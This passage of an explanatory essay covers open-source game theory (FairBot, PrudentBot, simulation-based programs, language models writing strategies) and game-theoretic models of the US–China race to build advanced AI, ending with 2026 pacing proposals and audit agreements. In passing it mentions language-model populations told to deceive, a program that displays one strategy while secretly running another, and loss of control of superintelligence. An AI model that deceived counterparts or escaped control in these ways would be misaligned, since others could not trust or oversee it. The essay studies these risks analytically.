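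The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that they cooperate. The theorem states that if a system of proof can show "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for some statement, it can also prove the statement itself.

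If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and the statement would be true. This reasoning can be carried out in the proof system itself, so the system can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails.

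A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but two copies of a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) puts the theory of these limited programs into Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator and earns 5 points.

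### Running the other program

Proving what the other program will do is hard when it is, say, a large neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. Running the other program to see what it does seems easier, but if both programs try this, neither will ever finish, because each run of one starts a run of the other.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution was to let the program stop simulating at random. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates outright. Each program earlier in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε at 0.1, a chain contains ten programs on average. Against this program,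 one that always defects gets 5 points a tenth of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.4 instead of the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

This is essentially tit-for-tat. Cooper and colleagues view the chain of simulations as an imaginary repeated game, in which the chance that the chain continues, 1 − ε, corresponds to the continuation probability w. With the standard payoffs, some other program does better against this one if ε exceeds 1/3, just as tit-for-tat needs a w of at least 2/3.

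Oesterheld also shows that his program, FairBot and PrudentBot all cooperate with one another if ε is small and PrudentBot allows for an opponent that occasionally cooperates at random. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. A program that simulated each of two opponents with probability 0.9 would start 1.8 new simulations on average, each of which would start more, so the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, but they prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

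### Language models as programmers

Until recently, people wrote all these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

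In a further experiment, the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and revised them over ten matches, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match. After that, the model mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which don't need to read the opponent's code. The experiment shows that language models can take part in games between programs, but much of the cooperation probably came from repetition. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, populations of models told to cooperate and populations told to deceive were both stable.

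*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using a language model to interpret the other player's program approximately, which would be more practical than searching for proofs. But a language model can misread a program, so this approach lacks the safety that FairBot gets from relying on proofs, which cannot be mistaken.

All of these schemes assume that each player can see the code the other will actually run, and that neither can swap programs after reading the other's. A player who displays FairBot but secretly runs a program that always defects gets 5 points against a real FairBot. People and governments rarely meet these conditions, because they can announce a rule and then break it.

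Reading the other program's code doesn't guarantee cooperation, either. If Column submits a program that always defects, Row can earn at most 1 with any program, so two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game survives in the same way. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation sustainable, and evolving populations also cooperated more.

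### Conditional commitments

A program that cooperates only with cooperators is one kind of conditional commitment, a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. Such commitments are central to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI systems that help people and machines cooperate. The agenda lists four capabilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It uses the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the last two.

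Dafoe and colleagues show why understanding matters with a different game, in which Row wants to cooperate but doesn't know that Column does too. Communication matters in the stag hunt, where a hunter who announces "stag" has every reason to mean it. In chicken, an unconditional commitment is enough, because if one driver can no longer swerve, the other will.

A conditional commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma, but better information or an unconditional commitment can't. The players already know all the payoffs, and if Row makes a binding promise to cooperate, Column still does better to defect. If Row instead promises to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. Reading the other player's code helps only because the programs are commitments. A player who could read Column's program and then pick any move would still defect.

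David Hume described the same difficulty in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later won't help with the earlier harvest because he expects no help in return, and both lose their harvests. With the standard payoffs, a farmer who has already received help gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by returning the favour. If he could bind himself in advance to do whatever his neighbour did, his neighbour would help and both would get 3.

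Such a commitment is hard to make alone, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, because the player has to commit to a response to each thing the others might do. Most existing commitments of this kind probably need everyone's consent, as a contract does. One exception is a compact in which American states each promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. Institutions can also change the game by repeating it, linking it to other dealings between the same players, or adding penalties for defection.

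## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue for racing to build advanced AI usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, often without using the term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China would not last. In his view, whoever first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a decisive advantage, so each side would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes Aschenbrenner at length and tries to refute the argument.

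Two studies from RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the game, treat the race more cautiously. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and each loses c if either speeds up. At the same pace, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one speeds up, the other's chance falls from one half to x. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the loss c. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3, that gain is 1.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 3.

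*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, but adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could make cooperation possible. The paper therefore treats the prisoner's dilemma as one possible case.

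If racing counts as defecting and pausing as cooperating, the argument needs five premises:

1. If the other side pauses, racing is better than pausing.
2. If the other side races, racing is better than pausing.
3. Both sides prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.
4. Nobody can verify or enforce an agreement to pause.
5. There are two players, and each chooses once.

The first three make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the last two rule out the usual ways of escaping one.

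### If the other side pauses

The LessWrong post tests the first premise with a simple model. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth D to both sides, where D is negative. Whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it with probability q. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

A side that races alone gets W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q. This beats the 0 from a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, which means that q must be below a threshold:

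q* = W/(W + |D|)

If W is 1 and D is −9, the threshold is 10%. If both sides race, each side's expected payoff is qD, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out. A side that pauses while the other races has an expected payoff of −(1 − q)W + qD.

| q | T | R | P | S | Game | Pausing pays if the other side's chance of pausing is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never pays |
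| 12% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | Stag hunt | 11% |

Hunter Ash, another defender of racing whom the post quotes, claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that holds only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%.

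The first premise is therefore false for anyone who puts q above the threshold, but whether to pause still depends on trust. At a q of 20%, a side that pauses gets 0 if the other pauses and −2.6 if it races, while a side that races gets −1 or −1.8 respectively. Pausing is better only if the other side pauses with a probability above 4/9, or about 44%. Just above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, but each side needs to be almost certain that the other will pause.

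The threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because nobody can lose to a rival that has paused. The post correctly concludes that Ash's fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear does increase the trust needed. At a q of 20%, the trust needed rises from 44% to 71% if losing is worth −5 instead of −1.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes racing dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished, losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple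 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly objects that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could build superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

The prize may also be smaller than advocates of racing assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that rivals can steal a leading model, train their own on its output or sabotage the data centres that run it, so a lead may not last long enough for the leader to dominate anyone. They begin with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S, which make a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of a mutual race and T to 3 because the prize is doubtful. Racing alone now has the same payoff as a mutual pause, so they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing still never does worse than pausing in this table, and it does better if the other side races.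 Pausing becomes the better reply to a pause only if cooperation brings some further benefit, and they go on to argue that it does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be a small loss compared with the value of winning, both race. If they think it would be a large loss, both pause. Between these two cases, the game can be a stag hunt. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard does not help, since it races even if it is sure the leader has paused.

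Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but becoming more likely, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, government initiatives and opinion polls. These show growing concern, but not how the American or Chinese government would weigh a catastrophe against winning the race.

### If the other side races

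The second premise, that racing beats pausing when the other side races, looks safer. It always holds in the LessWrong model, by a margin of (1 − q)W, and it also holds in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. But both models assume that a second racer adds no danger. This is an odd assumption, since the usual worry about a race is that competition makes everyone less careful. Abraham and colleagues list it among the assumptions that later work could change.

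Suppose q is 20% with one racer and higher with two. A side that pauses while the other races still gets −2.6. If both race, each side gets −9 times the two-racer q, which is worse than −2.6 once that q is above 29%. Pausing is then better whatever the other side does. If q is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, the game is chicken, since each side wants to race only if the other doesn't.

A state that expects its rival to race may reasonably race too. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If domination by China would be as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race, but argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes the other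 side more likely to race. They did not think a true race had begun when they wrote in 2025, and cited research that found little evidence of China pursuing one.

### Whether both sides want a pause

The LessWrong model gives a mutual pause a value of 0, as if waiting did no harm. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone who expects such cures, delay means more deaths, and a mutual race may look better than a mutual pause.

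The game would then be deadlock, and a small change to the model is enough to produce this. If losing is worth −0.5 instead of −1, because the loser shares in some of the benefits, both sides prefer a mutual race whenever q is below about 2.7%.

### Different estimates and hidden projects

Each side acts on its own estimate of q, so one side's low estimate can be enough to start a race that the other would rather avoid. Suppose both sides place the same values on winning and catastrophe, but one puts q at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but it races because it expects the first to.

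The LessWrong post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and argues that cooperation makes sense by the company heads' own estimates. But 10% only just meets the threshold, which depends on how much they value winning. A commenter on the post suggests that someone who imagines spreading their values across the universe might see winning as at least as good as a catastrophe would be bad. That would raise the threshold to at least 50%.

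Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout concerns the fourth premise. If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs only reassurance that the other is pausing, so inspection can work without penalties. Katzke and Futerman add that the inspection need not be perfect. Their payoff table swaps the two mixed outcomes. Once that is corrected, T, R, P and S are 2, 10, 1 and 0, and a side should pause if it thinks the chance that the other is pausing is above 1/9. In the LessWrong model, the threshold is 4/9 when q is 20%, so how good the inspection must be depends heavily on the numbers assumed.

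They think a secret project would be hard to hide, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They grant that hiding one could become easier if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power. Inspection can also reveal military secrets, which is one reason arms control treaties are rare.

Some kinds of information may make a race more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, with the first formal model of how competing AI teams give up safety for speed. In that model, extra teams can add to the danger, and so can knowing more about rivals' progress. This is consistent with the case for inspection, because knowing whether a rival has paused is different from knowing how close it is to winning. A useful inspection would show whether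 a rival is complying while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

### More players and more rounds

The fifth premise is false, since several companies and at least two governments are involved. More players make a pause harder to sustain, because a single racer can ruin it. If a company still needed a 4/9 chance that all its rivals were pausing before it would pause too, and it had five rivals who decided independently, each rival would have to be about 85% likely to pause.

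More rounds can help, since a side that speeds up early can expect the other to do the same. But building advanced AI first may end the game. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving each round a probability p that nobody has succeeded yet, which acts like the continuation probability in an ordinary repeated game. If p is high, cooperation can last as long as both sides are better off in the meantime when both keep a normal pace than when both race. As success seems more imminent, p falls, and the threat of later retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent.

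### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

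| | Other plays Safe | Other plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Payoff for Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A single round is therefore a deadlock, with T, P, R and S at 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6. But a player who won or tied the whole race could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

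Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 with the maximum risk at 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. So at 10%, the race as a whole is still close to a deadlock. At 60%, it is a dilemma, and Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the equilibria among four simple strategies all begin with Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the other player, as in tit-for-tat.

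They had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. In a further analysis of 338 players, people mostly responded to their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe.

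The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. The experiment also left out the most important feature of the models, which is that one player's mistake can ruin both. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment shows that people copy a rival's risky choices, but not how they behave when the danger is shared.

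### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress.

Amodei's essay followed in September and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents, with the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

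Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the first step a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift would have a downside but thought it worthwhile.

Outside inspection mainly affects the fourth premise, because it gives each company a reason to believe that the others are keeping their word. In the LessWrong model with q at 20%, raising that belief from 40% to 50% is enough to make pausing the better choice. With q at 5%, inspection alone doesn't make pausing the better choice, since a company that is certain its rival has paused still gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing would also have to bring a penalty of more than 0.5 or lead the rival to speed up too.

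Common tests could also affect the first premise. If every company trusts the same tests, their estimates of q should converge, making a single optimist less likely to start a race. But if companies use the extra time to make AI safer, as Amodei intends, q itself falls and racing becomes more tempting. A fall from 20% to 5% turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, although each side then loses 0.45 instead of 1.8 in a mutual race.

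So far the companies have made more progress on inspection than on penalties. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will continue to let the companies regulate themselves.

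On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In early December the White House said AI labs would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

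Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A company that thought racing was always better would do this only if it lost very little by waiting. Amodei had argued in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, so the delay may be better evidence that a company loses little by slowing slightly than that Anthropic would accept a long pause.

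All six companies in the accord are American, so the accord does little to change the game between the United States and China that Aschenbrenner described. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for AI that builds its own successors.
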